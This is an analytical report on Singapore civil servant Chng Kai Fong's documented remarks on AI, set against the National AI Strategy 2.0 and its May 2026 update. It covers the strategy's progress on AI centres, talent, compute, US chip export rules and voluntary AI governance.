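# Chng Kai Fong's public statements on Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0

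## Chng Kai Fong's role and what the strategy says

National AI Strategy 2.0 (NAIS 2.0) is Singapore's second national plan for artificial intelligence. Singapore's AI plans developed within Smart Nation, the government's long-running programme to digitalise public services and the economy. The government launched NAIS 2.0 on 4 December 2023, four years after the first plan, and published an update in May 2026. By then, a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was directing AI policy, according to Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy*.

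Chng Kai Fong is the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which carries out the strategy. He is not a minister, he did not launch the strategy, and he took up that post more than two years after the launch. The value of his public remarks on AI as evidence about the strategy or his own views therefore depends a good deal on which post he held when he made them.

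### Chng's posts

Early in his career, Chng worked in the ministries for information, home affairs and trade, at the Civil Service College, and for two years at the oil company Shell. In 2014 he became principal private secretary to Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister. In 2017 he became managing director of the Economic Development Board, the agency that works to attract foreign investors. The Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) outlines this career.

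Chng's first digital post was second permanent secretary of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which he took up on 4 October 2021, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2021). A permanent secretary is the top civil servant in a ministry, and a second permanent secretary ranks just below. On 1 April 2022 he took on the same rank for cybersecurity and at the Ministry of Communications and Information, as MDDI was then called. One later official notice dates all three posts to 2021, but the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022), written at the time, confirms the 2022 date. In May 2023 he became Permanent Secretary (Development) in all three places, but the ministry's lead official from 2022 until 2026 was Joseph Leong, whose title covered the whole ministry.

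Chng gave up the Smart Nation post on 1 October 2023, two months before the launch of NAIS 2.0, and kept the other two, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2023). The ministry and the Smart Nation Group issued the launch announcement together, so by then he was a senior official in one of the two bodies behind it. The government had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations, which can hardly have started in October, so he very probably held both jobs during part of the drafting. Neither the announcement nor the launch speech mentions him, so they don't show how much of the text was his work.

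He got the Smart Nation portfolio back on 1 October 2025, when its holder, Augustin Lee, left for the trade ministry, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2025). On 1 April 2026, Chng succeeded Leong as permanent secretary for MDDI as a whole, for Smart Nation and for cybersecurity. MDDI still listed him in those three posts in November 2026, alongside a Government Chief AI Officer, He Ruimin, and a deputy secretary whose title includes AI. These two colleagues also speak for the government on AI, and their statements should not be attributed to Chng.

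### What a permanent secretary speaks for

*Speech by Prime Minister Mr Lee Hsien Loong at the Administrative Service* (2016) describes how ministers and officials divide their work. Lee gave it to the Administrative Service, the corps from which Singapore draws its top civil servants, when Chng was his principal private secretary. Lee said that Singapore has, in form, the British system, in which elected leaders work with a non-partisan civil service that stays when governments change. Ministers judge the public mood, decide the country's direction and win public support for policies. Civil servants turn political goals into workable policy, or tactfully tell the minister why they cannot. They must be politically impartial, and key officers may not join a party. But they serve the elected government and are not independent of it as judges are.

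A permanent secretary who gives a speech about AI is therefore explaining what the government wants and why. If he disagreed, he would be expected to tell the minister privately. Such speeches are good evidence of official reasoning but rather weak evidence of what the speaker privately believes, though the two may well coincide. Lee thought the system worked largely because ministers and senior officials hold the same basic beliefs, one being that Singapore must survive in a harsh world where "no one owes us a living". An official who argues that Singapore needs AI because it is small is repeating something Lee expected everyone at that level to believe, so it would be a mistake to read the argument as a personal theory. The speaker's own views are more likely to show in his examples and in what he chooses to stress.

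### The 2019 strategy

The first plan, Smart Nation's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, came out in 2019 with a foreword by Lee. Its goal was for Singapore to lead by 2030 in developing and deploying scalable AI in sectors of high value to its citizens and businesses. The government named nine such sectors, including finance, healthcare, transport and government itself.

The stress fell on deployment. Often, the government argued, the technology is ready and the bottleneck is the ability to redesign processes, systems and regulation around it. A small state whose agencies, companies and universities coordinate easily ought to be good at that. The method was what the strategy called an "AI deployment loop": define a problem that AI could help with, develop and test a solution, scale it up, and use the lessons to go round again faster. Five National AI Projects were to put the loop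 to work:

- freight planning, to cut wasted truck trips and congestion around the port
- municipal services, to make responses to residents quicker and more reliable
- prediction and management of chronic disease
- personalised education, through adaptive learning and assessment
- border clearance, to tighten security while making travel easier

The freight project gives an idea of the scale, since it dealt with a well-defined problem and a known set of parties. Port operators, container depots and hauliers ran separate systems and did much of their planning by hand, so trucks often earned money in only one direction. The plan was to build a trusted platform for exchanging data, then use AI to pool jobs and assign them to trucks as demand changed.

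Five "ecosystem enablers" accompanied the projects: partnership between researchers, industry and government; talent and education; data; a "progressive and trusted environment"; and international collaboration. Most reappear in the 2023 strategy under similar names.

### The structure of NAIS 2.0

The second strategy has two goals. "Excellence" means developing outstanding AI capability in a few selected areas, and "empowerment" means enabling people, businesses and communities to use AI with confidence and discernment. AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), an archived copy of most of the text, shows that the government divided the work into three "systems", ten enablers and fifteen actions over three to five years.

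The first system, activity drivers, consists of industry, government and research, the three groups that the government expects to use AI. The second, people and communities, covers the supply of skilled workers, their training and the places where they meet. The third, infrastructure and environment, covers chips, data, rules and foreign relations.

| System | Enabler | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry | 1. Attract AI Centres of Excellence; 2. Strengthen AI start-ups |
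| | Government | 3. Raise public-service productivity |
| | Research | 4. Update national AI research plans |
| People and communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI "creators"; 6. Raise the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 |
| | Capabilities | 7. Spread AI among enterprises; 8. Train workers sector by sector |
| | Placemaking | 9. Set up a physical site for the AI community |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute | 10. Increase high-performance computing in Singapore |
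| | Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technologies; 12. Open government data for the public good |
| | Trusted environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose; 14. Raise the security baseline |
| | Leader in thought and action | 15. Act as an international partner on AI innovation and governance |

In the first action, an AI Centre of Excellence is a team that a company sets up in Singapore to develop and apply AI. The government wanted these teams to own core AI products and create intellectual property, not just tune existing business processes. It also intended to explore shared centres for whole sectors. Its own departments would be early customers, whose demand would help commercial AI tools develop.

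Singapore's supply of compute (the chips, data centres and supercomputers that AI needs) is limited because data centres use power, water, land and carbon allowances, which are all scarce there. The government expected industry to take most of the supply and planned to reserve a small share for research and public-interest projects that would otherwise struggle to get chips.

On regulation, the government accepted that AI risks range from poor model quality to loss of control and existential risk, and said it was open to all perspectives on them. It promised to work with partners on alignment (making AI systems act on suitable human values) and on evaluations. But it wanted rules to vary with the use, with more care taken over software that helps hiring managers pick candidates than over software that improves a video game. It also left room for experimentation, arguing that nobody yet has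 a full view of the risks.

Only one of the fifteen actions, the one on practitioners, has a numerical target. Several others commit the government to explore, consider or assess the feasibility of something, and it said it would keep all fifteen under review. This flexibility is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but it also means that many of the actions could count as fulfilled on fairly little evidence.

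### Three separate shifts

OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), which Singapore's official contact point entered in a register of national AI policies, lists three shifts from the first strategy. The government's wording treats seeing AI as a necessity and moving from projects to systems as separate changes, though short accounts of NAIS 2.0 tend to combine them.

"From Opportunity to Necessity" means that people "must know AI, not just see it as a good to have", and that the country needs skilled users as well as technical experts. "From Local to Global" means that Singaporean firms and researchers should aim to be among the world's best and work with leading networks abroad. "From Projects to Systems" means that Singapore has to go beyond flagship projects and bring together people, resources and infrastructure, at home and abroad, so that AI solutions can spread at scale. An early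 summary by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, also lists three differences, but puts projects and systems first.

The distinction has some substance, because a government could decide that everyone must know AI and still pursue that through a longer list of flagship projects, or it could build shared computing and data services for a technology it regarded as optional. The two shifts are linked in practice, because if the whole workforce has to be able to use AI, five projects will not reach most of it.

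In ETHOS's *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview for the civil service's journal, two of the officials responsible explained different parts of the change. Andrea Phua, a director in the government's National AI Group, gave the necessity argument, describing how she saw a young nephew generate an AI image at home and realised that AI was no longer something to avoid or leave to technologists. He Ruimin, the Chief AI Officer, gave a technical reason for the systems approach. One person with a laptop can build a handwriting recogniser, but a generative AI application needs specialised chips, global data sets, language-model companies and application developers, and someone has to coordinate them. He added that partial effort brings results in most public policy but not in AI, where 80 per cent of the work achieves nothing until talent, data, computing power and a useful application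 come together. If he is right, a project that lacks one of these may yield very little, and it makes sense for the government to supply them as shared resources.

The 2023 strategy differs less from the 2019 one than the labels suggest. The first strategy called AI a "golden opportunity", but it also warned that societies unable to adapt would fall behind, and in his foreword Lee wrote that Singapore had to build deep digital capabilities "to survive and thrive". It therefore already presented AI as a national necessity. The second strategy added a demand on individuals by making confident use of AI by ordinary workers and businesses half of its purpose. The 2019 plan also had enablers alongside its projects, and the 2023 plan still promises industry an approach built on particular sectors and use cases, but the enablers have replaced the projects at the centre of the plan.

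### Wong's launch speech

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, presented the strategy at a conference of AI experts in Singapore. His speech, *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* (2023), followed the plan's main headings: talent, industry, research, compute, a trusted environment and international partnerships. He called Singapore "a tiny little island, with no natural resources" that could not compete directly on size or money, and based his hopes for it on its skilled workforce, well-connected society and trusted environment where things work.

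Wong was more definite about regulation than the strategy is. He said governments had largely left social media alone and everyone was now suffering the consequences, but he thought strict rules for AI at this stage would also be a mistake. Requiring proof that an AI system would cause no harm before licensing it would probably "choke off all potential innovation", he said. He preferred regulatory sandboxes, which let firms experiment under supervision, with guardrails against systemic risk.

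Press reports made this speech the source of the "necessity" message. HRM Asia's *Singapore revamps national AI strategy for global leadership* reports Wong declaring that AI is no longer a luxury but a necessity for all. The published text contains neither the word "necessity" nor the contrast with something merely good to have. It includes asides to the audience, so it looks like a record of what he said on the night and not just a script released beforehand. His closest statements were that "we must master AI" and that everyone in the workforce should be ready for it. He came a little closer to describing the other shift, remarking that many companies used AI project by project and that Singapore wanted to do more. The New Paper's *S’pore to triple AI talent pool to 15,000 as part of national* correctly credited the line about AI being "no longer something good to have" to the strategy,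 and quoted Wong only on other points.

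## What Chng has said about AI in speeches and interviews

The line about necessity does not come from Chng either. OpenGov Asia's *Singapore's Commitment to AI for Public Good* (2024) attributes a version of it to Josephine Teo, the minister he serves under. Wong made the small-state argument at the launch, as Lim reported in *Singapore 'acutely aware' of global competition to be AI hub*. GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good* covers a speech on the strategy's three systems by Chang Sau Sheong, chief technology officer of GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. Chang's surname is easy to confuse with Chng's.

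Chng's documented remarks on AI come from an interview he gave while running the Economic Development Board and a speech in July 2022. Both predate NAIS 2.0, so they show only what he thought worth saying about AI before the government rewrote its plan.

### The gap after December 2023

I found no speech, panel, interview or article from after the launch in which Chng discusses AI, though there may well be some.

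The closest event to a speech by Chng on AI is a dinner talk on 2 July 2025 for corporate associates of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank. According to the notice from IPS (2025), Chng would discuss his ministry's part in digital change across the economy, government and society. The notice listed AI among the forces reshaping the country, along with cyber threats and the growing importance of public communication. The organiser wrote this before the event, and it doesn't include any of Chng's opinions. The dinner was for a single table of guests, so a public transcript was unlikely.

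One direct quotation from Chng in his current post appears in CSA's *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), an official release of 17 June. Chng thanked the retiring chief executive, David Koh, for building the agency from the ground up, and for Singapore's cybersecurity laws and its standing in cyber diplomacy. His remarks do not mention AI, though the release elsewhere credits Koh with developing Singapore's approach to AI security.

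Chng is also not among the twenty or so contributors listed in the AI issue of Ethos, the civil service's journal, published about a year after the launch. Teo wrote the foreword, and Joseph Leong, then the ministry's lead official, wrote the article on AI in the public service. Chng was probably absent because, until April 2026, the ministry had a more senior official to write such articles, as well as a Chief AI Officer. His absence is therefore weak evidence of how interested he was in the subject.

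In May 2026 Jasmin Lau, the minister of state in charge of GovTech, told its staff that their leaders, including "PS Kai Fong", agreed on what the agency should do and become. Later in the speech, she warned officers against using AI by reflex and giving up their critical thinking (Lau, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*). Her remark about agreement came before she turned to AI and concerned GovTech's direction, so it would be a stretch to attribute her warning to Chng.

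### The Economic Development Board interview

The Worldfolio published its interview with Chng as questions and answers, so the words appear as his own, though they were probably edited. The page is undated, but it identifies him as the board's managing director, which places it between 2017 and 2021. He was speaking to foreign readers as the official responsible for attracting investors, which may have influenced his praise of Singapore.

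Most of the interview is about economic history. Chng described how Singapore industrialised for export, opened to foreign multinationals when its neighbours were protecting local producers, and added modern services after a recession in the 1980s. He said that since the global financial crisis, growth has had to come from innovation because the country is reaching its limits on land, manpower and carbon.

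Because of those limits, Chng argued, Singapore cannot support industries that need a lot of land or labour, "but if it's digital, it's a game that we can play". He gave the example of cars, which Singapore once assembled for Ford until the business took up too much land to make sense. He thought autonomous vehicles gave the country another chance because it had semiconductor makers and a number of firms writing the software.

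When he turned to healthcare, Chng said every country has an AI strategy, so "you have to be very sharp and specific" about where you have an advantage. He thought Singapore had one in health because its system is compact and its electronic medical records are clean. Developers can test a model there and quickly find out whether it works. He cited Discovery AI, which pulls together patient data to help doctors make decisions. It comes from the National University Health System, a public hospital group.

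Chng said Singapore attracts data science teams because it is friendly to data scientists, and he named Alibaba, Google and Facebook as companies doing advanced work there. He wanted "not just research, but work that has deep capability". The government later asked for much the same from AI Centres of Excellence.

Chng's argument from scarcity is weaker for AI than for digital business in general. Software needs little land, but large AI models depend on data centres, which are constrained by land and carbon, two of the limits Chng gave as reasons to go digital. He did not discuss data centres in the interview. His advice to specialise applies better to AI, because a country short of compute has more reason to choose its fields carefully. The government later made excellence in selected areas one of its two goals.

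HCLI, a leadership institute, published two videos of Chng in 2019 from his time in the same job: *Chng Kai Fong on EDB’s Vision for an Innovation-Led Economy in Singapore* and *Chng Kai Fong on Singapore as an Attractive Place for Startups*. HCLI's descriptions of the videos do not mention AI.

### The STACK-X speech, July 2022

Chng's fullest known remarks on AI are from his opening address to the STACK-X Data Science Conference on 7 July 2022, when he was second permanent secretary of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group. GovTech set up the STACK-X community in 2019 to bring together people in and outside government who want to use technology for the public good. Chng directed much of the speech at fellow public servants. The source is a report that mixes quotation with paraphrase, published the same day by Vulcan Post, a Singapore business and technology site.

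Chng began by saying that AI is powerful because it can keep improving with more data until it exceeds human performance. Consumer internet services and financial technology had already made huge advances this way, and he expected more fields to follow as more of life became digital. "AI will know us better than we know ourselves," he said, and it would change how people work, so "in government, we all better get up to speed".

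That meant building data science and AI into the way officials make policy, run operations and deliver services. He gave two examples of agencies that had started. The National Environment Agency was working with GovTech on AI that identifies mosquito species. According to Vulcan Post's report, which is not a transcript, the Ministry of Manpower was using AI to improve "bomb searches". This is probably a mishearing of "job searches", since the ministry deals with employment.

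Chng then set out what government needed to do this on a larger scale. He put data first, because data quality matters before any AI does. He recalled that officials who asked another agency for data used to wait months and then receive a PDF. Under a new government data architecture, agencies met 99 per cent of internal requests within seven working days. They also had Vault for finding out what data exists and analytics.gov for analysing it. He still wanted government to capture more data and share it closer to real time, while taking account of security and privacy.

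Chng next discussed capability. The centre of government had produced guides and run bootcamps and courses, and GovTech had placed data science officers inside agencies to work alongside policymakers. Even so, Chng said, "not enough of us are using data to make decisions". The Economic Development Board, he said, had put all its data on a dashboard for staff to use in making decisions. When he asked how often they opened it, they sheepishly told him once a year. He concluded that using data had to become a habit across the organisation and a priority for its leaders.

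His last point was that the public sector lacks some of the expertise it needs and must work with people outside it. He wanted officials to be more confident and open, and to publish more data. He thought the right framework would let government and companies combine public and private data sets securely, while protecting privacy, and take on projects together.

The dashboard story is the most revealing part of the speech. The 99 per cent figure measures how fast officials can get data, while the story is about what happens once they have it. At the board, access was not the obstacle. The story reflects slightly badly on Chng, who was in charge there, and that makes it more credible than the usual official success story. It fits the government's 2019 argument that the bottleneck in AI is often the organisation and not the technology, but Chng was speaking from experience.

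### The speech and the ten enablers

The table compares Chng's remarks on both occasions with the ten enablers that the government adopted about seventeen months after the speech. A dash means the published account contains nothing on the subject.

| Enabler in NAIS 2.0 | STACK-X speech (2022) | Economic Development Board interview |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Joint projects with the private sector | Foreign technology companies; autonomous vehicles |
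| Government | AI in policymaking, operations and services | – |
| Research | – | Links with universities and research institutes |
| Talent | Data science officers placed in agencies | Singapore's appeal to data scientists |
| Capabilities | Guides, bootcamps and courses for officials | – |
| Placemaking | – | – |
| Compute | – | – |
| Data | Faster sharing, more publication, combining public and private data | Clean medical records |
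| Trusted environment | Data security and privacy | Rule of law and intellectual property, for business in general |
| Leader in thought and action | – | – |

Chng's statements match the strategy most closely on data. He had asked for more published data and for a safe way to combine public and private data sets, and the strategy's two data actions cover both. He had described safe combination only as an aim. The strategy adds a method, privacy technologies, some of which let organisations analyse data together without exposing the underlying records.

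Chng's remarks on capability resemble the strategy's "capabilities" enabler partly because they share a word. He was talking about public servants who ignore their dashboards, while the enabler concerns companies and the wider workforce. The part of the strategy closest to his complaint is the action on public-service productivity. His remarks on security and privacy cover only part of "trusted environment", which also includes regulation and the testing of AI systems.

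Partnership is a theme of both the speech and NAIS 2.0, but it is not one of NAIS 2.0's ten enablers. The government spread it across industry, research and international work. Partnership was one of the five enablers in the 2019 strategy, and Chng's speech touches on all of those except international collaboration. The speech therefore follows the older list more closely than the newer one, as one would expect in 2022, when the 2019 plan was still in force.

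Data, skills and cooperation were already government priorities in 2019. Chng repeated them in his 2022 speech, and the government kept them in the 2023 strategy. The overlap is not evidence that he shaped the new strategy, since any well-briefed official would probably have given a similar speech.

The most important omission from the speech, at least as Vulcan Post reports it, is compute. Chng attributed AI's progress to data, which fairly described the systems government agencies were then using, such as a program that recognises mosquitoes. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months later, in November 2022, and the large models behind such products made access to chips a question for governments. In its OECD register entry, Singapore gives recent advances, especially in generative AI, as the background to its new strategy. Chng may have thought compute was unimportant in 2022, or that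 it was off topic at a conference on data.

### Whether his views changed

Vulcan Post's report does not mention Singapore's size either. Chng had already linked AI to the country's smallness in the interview, while he was at the Economic Development Board, so any later remark by him on the subject does not mark a change of mind. Either he left the point out of the speech or the reporter did. The difference in audience is enough to explain the omission, since the speech was for public servants at a data conference, who do not need to be told why they should choose Singapore, as investors do.

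For the same reason, the two accounts do not establish a trend. Chng spoke once as an investment promoter and once as a digital government official, so differences between the accounts may reflect his job more than his own views. Determining whether his views have changed would require a full text of him speaking on similar questions after the launch, ideally from his time in charge of the whole ministry.

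### AI risk

Chng's comments on risk concern data. In the speech, he wanted agencies to consider security and privacy as they collected and shared more data, and he repeated the point about combining public and private data. He presumably had in mind leaks and misuse of personal records, which come from the information fed into an AI system rather than from how the system behaves. He used his line about AI knowing us better than we know ourselves to urge civil servants to catch up, though it could easily serve as a warning about surveillance.

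Chng has made no documented statement on loss of control, catastrophic misuse or existential risk. The government acknowledged existential risk in NAIS 2.0, and his office means he would be expected to represent that position in public, whatever his own view. He may be seriously concerned about these risks or indifferent to them, or he may never have faced the question in public. In July 2022 few senior officials anywhere were discussing such risks openly, and a conference on government data was an unlikely place to raise them.

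## The case for a small state and the record since 2023

In his interview at the Economic Development Board, Chng argued that a country short of land and labour should compete digitally. Other officials have made the argument more fully since NAIS 2.0 launched, and some evidence is now available to judge it.

### Using AI instead of building it

By 2024 Jacqueline Poh held Chng's old job at the board. At Fortune's AI conference in Singapore that July, she said the country wanted to be "the most AI-powered economy in the world" and cared less about having the most data centres or large language models (Fortune, 2024). She called this a choice and cited the precedent of Smart Nation, which took more than ten years to spread digital tools through the economy. She put the digital economy at between 17 and 20 per cent of GDP.

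Simon Chesterman described the same position more as a constraint. He is a vice-provost at the National University of Singapore and also works on AI governance for AI Singapore, a government-sponsored body that promotes AI, so he is closer to an adviser than an outside critic. On a panel at the conference, which Fortune also recorded, he said a country like Singapore could never compete with China and the United States on scale and had to try to do so on quality. AI needs talent, data and computing power, and he thought talent was where a small country might make a difference. He compared AI to electricity, which most people need to know how to use without being electricians. He also saw an advantage in small size, because regulators, companies and researchers can sit round one table. He said Singapore would never be the dominant player, so it should aim to be an "indispensable partner".

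Andrea Phua of the National AI Group, who was on the same panel, said the strategy was meant to make industries more competitive, improve government services and give citizens confidence in the technology. The moderator asked whether a country this small could stay neutral between the big AI powers. Phua replied that the choice was artificial. She said Singapore worked closely with the American government and American companies, and also talked to the Chinese government about AI governance.

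Josephine Teo, the minister, was blunter that month. "We aren't trying to be an AI superpower," she told a reporter, according to *Singapore’s AI ambitions* (Chandler, 2024).

The argument is sensible, since a bank or a port can gain a lot from a model that someone else paid to train. But it depends on foreign companies continuing to sell Singapore chips and models, and on their governments allowing it, which was easier to take for granted in July 2024 than it is now.

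### Industry: 70 centres and uncertain returns

Poh said the government was looking for 100 companies to set up AI Centres of Excellence. She wanted firms with plenty of data and clear problems to solve, such as the airport, the port, banks and drug manufacturers. The 2023 strategy set no number for this action, so the 100 is probably the Economic Development Board's working target.

The Singapore government counted more than 70 centres in its May 2026 update to the strategy. If the count started near zero in December 2023 and keeps growing at the same rate, it should reach 100 around the middle of 2027, within the strategy's three to five years.

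The centres vary a lot, though. In 2023 the government wanted teams that own core AI products and create intellectual property. Sea, which runs the shopping platform Shopee, fits that description because it has built its own foundation models for search, advertising and customer service. At Carro, a used-car marketplace, employees use the centre to build tools that simplify their daily work. Oracle's centre is a place for other companies to train staff and experiment. These may all be worth having, but the total number of centres doesn't show how many do what the government originally asked for.

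AI adoption has also risen quickly. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent, and the share of larger firms from 44.0 to 62.5 per cent. The strategy was barely a year old by then, so I think most of the increase came from the arrival of cheap generative AI.

It is much less clear whether these firms are making money from AI. The government acknowledged in the update that relatively few businesses have seen returns across the whole enterprise, but its source was a global McKinsey survey, and it gave no equivalent figure for Singapore. The local evidence is mostly anecdotal. The journalist Grace Chng (2026) reported in *From CPF Board to Seatrium, some Singapore organisations lead AI race* that a few organisations were putting AI to meaningful use while many others struggled to find good returns. One of her examples of success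 was the Central Provident Fund Board, which runs the national retirement savings scheme and uses AI to transcribe conversations with customers. Its deputy chief executive reported time savings and support from staff, but he was speaking at a Microsoft event, where speakers are likely to be satisfied users.

The most concrete figure comes from a shared centre for manufacturers, which has supported close to 30 firms. One of them, Sunningdale, tested a system for detecting defects, and early trials suggested it could save the company more than S$150,000 a year per product.

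Poh herself had warned that some companies were running AI projects only because the board had told them to. In her view, a project should aim either to scale up or to teach the organisation something, and many pilots stalled because they did neither. A company running such a pilot could still count as an adopter.

### Talent: a target without a current count

Chesterman argued that talent is the one input a small country can do much about. If he is right, the target of 15,000 AI practitioners is the most important number in the strategy. The government meant to triple the existing pool over five years, which implies a starting point of about 5,000. It used "practitioners" to mean people with technical skills such as data science and machine learning.

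In its May 2026 update, the government repeated the target and reported "good momentum" towards it. It listed training schemes, including industry placements and apprenticeships, but did not say how many practitioners there were. A count would have been useful, since about half of the five years had passed.

One of the schemes, AI Singapore's apprenticeship programme, advertises that over 90 per cent of its graduates find placements. In a written question that MDDI (2026) published in February, Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked what share of those graduates had gone to AI Singapore itself or to affiliated bodies, and how the ministry made sure that the figure reflected real market demand. It's a good question, because a programme that hires many of its own graduates can report a high placement rate even if other employers don't want them.

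Meanwhile the government has shifted its attention to a much larger group, people who are not AI specialists. It called their growing value the "biggest shift since 2023". It now wants 100,000 workers, starting with accountants and lawyers, to become "AI bilingual" over three years, which means knowing their own field well and being able to apply AI in it. Teo has presented this as a way forward for people already in work, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Singapore curates 2,000 AI job, training opportunities* (2026).

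Finance is furthest along, at least in its commitments. Twenty-three institutions have promised to train all their employees in Singapore, more than 80,000 people, in AI by 2028, and over half of those employees have already had training, according to Xinhua's *Singapore finance sector to train 80,000 staff in AI by 2028* (2026).

The shift follows from the electricity comparison and probably makes the original target less important. AI now writes a lot of code, and the government wants technology workers to move from writing code to directing systems of AI agents. Someone who counted as a practitioner in 2023 may need different skills by 2028. But the number of people trained is a weak measure of ability, and a short course is much easier to provide than the deep knowledge of a field that being "bilingual" also requires.

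That knowledge usually comes from years of junior work, some of which AI can now do. Prime Minister Wong seems to have had this in mind when he said in an October 2026 speech that students should keep basic skills such as mathematics and that employers should mentor junior staff (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*).

### Compute: American clouds and American rules

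In 2023 the government treated chips as a serious constraint. Phua later explained in ETHOS how officials had come to worry less about them. When ChatGPT took off, there was great anxiety about getting the chips that run large models. Officials then realised that owning chips does not create value in itself, and that people trying to solve problems with AI would rather not think about hardware. Singapore was already a regional centre for cloud computing, so the government worked with companies such as Google, which had chips and engineers there, instead of negotiating big contracts for chips.

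The spending reflects that decision. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029. Their combined total is roughly thirty times the approximately S$1 billion the government has committed to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030. The national supercomputing centre's ASPIRE 2A+ machine has 320 Nvidia H100 chips. That is enough for useful research, including a speech model for the region's languages, but companies at the frontier train on clusters hundreds of times larger. Another machine, ASPIRE 2B, was due from 2026.

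Land and energy limit how far this can go. Chandler reported that Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and that operators went to Malaysia and Indonesia. By 2024 Singapore had more than 70 data centres with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and a new road map allowed up to 530 megawatts more under stricter environmental standards. Poh said data centres just across the border could make up part of the shortage, because they are close enough to respond quickly and could hold less sensitive data.

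On 16 November 2026 the United States made both halves of this plan harder by introducing a rule that requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly funnelled more than US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the rule could end the region's data centre boom. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Teo responded by seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

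Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the companies meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). If the final rule keeps this exemption, Amazon and Microsoft can probably carry on much as before. A Singaporean cloud company would need a licence, and the national supercomputing centre apparently would too. Phua's approach of relying on foreign clouds therefore holds up better than a plan to buy chips would have. However, it also makes Singapore more dependent on American companies, which fits poorly with its wish to have partners on all sides.

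Darius Liu, a team leader on SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, raised a similar worry about models when Chandler interviewed him: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" SEA-LION is open-source, and nobody can remotely switch off a model that users have already downloaded. By May 2026 it had more than 60 deployments across the region. But AI Singapore develops it with Google, Alibaba and other foreign companies, so it protects better against losing access to existing models than against falling behind on new ones.

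### Trust: voluntary rules and the case for binding ones

Singapore has mostly tried to make AI trustworthy through guidance and testing. It published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and another in 2026 for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The government says Singapore was the first country to issue guidelines for agents.

Much of the testing runs through the AI Verify Foundation, which the government launched in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools. Shameek Kundu, who had just become its head when he joined Chesterman and Phua on the 2024 panel, said the aim was to help companies adopt AI safely, not to give them boxes to tick. In one of its schemes, independent firms test AI applications that are already in use or about to be. By May 2026 they had tested 30 applications across 14 sectors. That is a reasonable number for learning how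 to test, but far too small for the public to learn much from it about the AI systems they encounter every day.

Joseph Leong, then the top official at Chng's ministry, wrote in Ethos' *AI in the Public Service* (2025) that "there is only so much our domestic laws can do" because companies mostly build and deploy AI from outside Singapore. He concluded that Singapore should get involved early in writing international rules, and that agencies with expertise in a field should govern how AI is used in it.

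The obvious case for binding rules is that a company can skip a voluntary test it expects to fail. Chesterman himself told Chandler that too little regulation puts citizens at risk and undermines public trust. The risks have also grown since 2023. Teo listed autonomous agents, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust in information among them in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (2026). In September 2026 Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), but voluntary guidance cannot force companies to ensure this.

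Chesterman replies that too much regulation scares off foreign partners and stifles innovation. The danger is greater for a small economy, because companies can take their work elsewhere and lose little. Teo made a related point when she told the same summit that Singapore's domestic market "may not warrant so much attention" on its own.

I think this reply, like Leong's point about domestic law, is strongest for companies that develop AI and much weaker for organisations that use it. Singapore can do little about how a company in California trains a model, and that company could well leave if the rules were burdensome. But a Singaporean hospital cannot move abroad to avoid a rule about diagnosis, and Singapore can regulate how the hospital uses a model wherever the model was made. Clear rules might even attract some companies, since Teo names the country's record of trusted adoption as one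 of its main selling points.

The government said in the update that it was "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation" (a law covering AI across all sectors) and that it would not hesitate to legislate where this was necessary and effective.

### The National AI Council and the May 2026 update

Wong announced the National AI Council in the February 2026 budget and chairs it. Its main work is a set of national AI missions, which aim to transform four sectors: advanced manufacturing, financial services, healthcare and connectivity (air, sea and land transport). Together these sectors make up about 40 per cent of GDP.

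The update followed on 20 May 2026. Teo fairly described it as a "double-click" on the existing strategy, not a reboot. The government kept the vision of AI for the public good, the practitioner target and all ten enablers. It renamed one enabler, "placemaking", which had meant a physical site for the AI community, as "ecosystem integration", with more stress on joint projects between companies, researchers and agencies. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) sets out a new priority for each enabler.

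Several of the priorities are narrower or more practical than before. The government now says that each mission needs the right data sets, with safeguards, and that publishing more data is not enough. It wants to make AI use fewer resources as well as secure more computing power. It also warns more openly that a small group of firms, workers and countries could pull far ahead of the rest. Its main response for business is a three-year programme to help 10,000 smaller firms move from experimenting with AI to using it regularly.

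About 73,000 public officers now use an AI assistant called Pair every month, and every public officer is to take a course in AI literacy. This is more encouraging than the dashboard Chng's staff opened once a year, but monthly use doesn't show whether decisions have improved.

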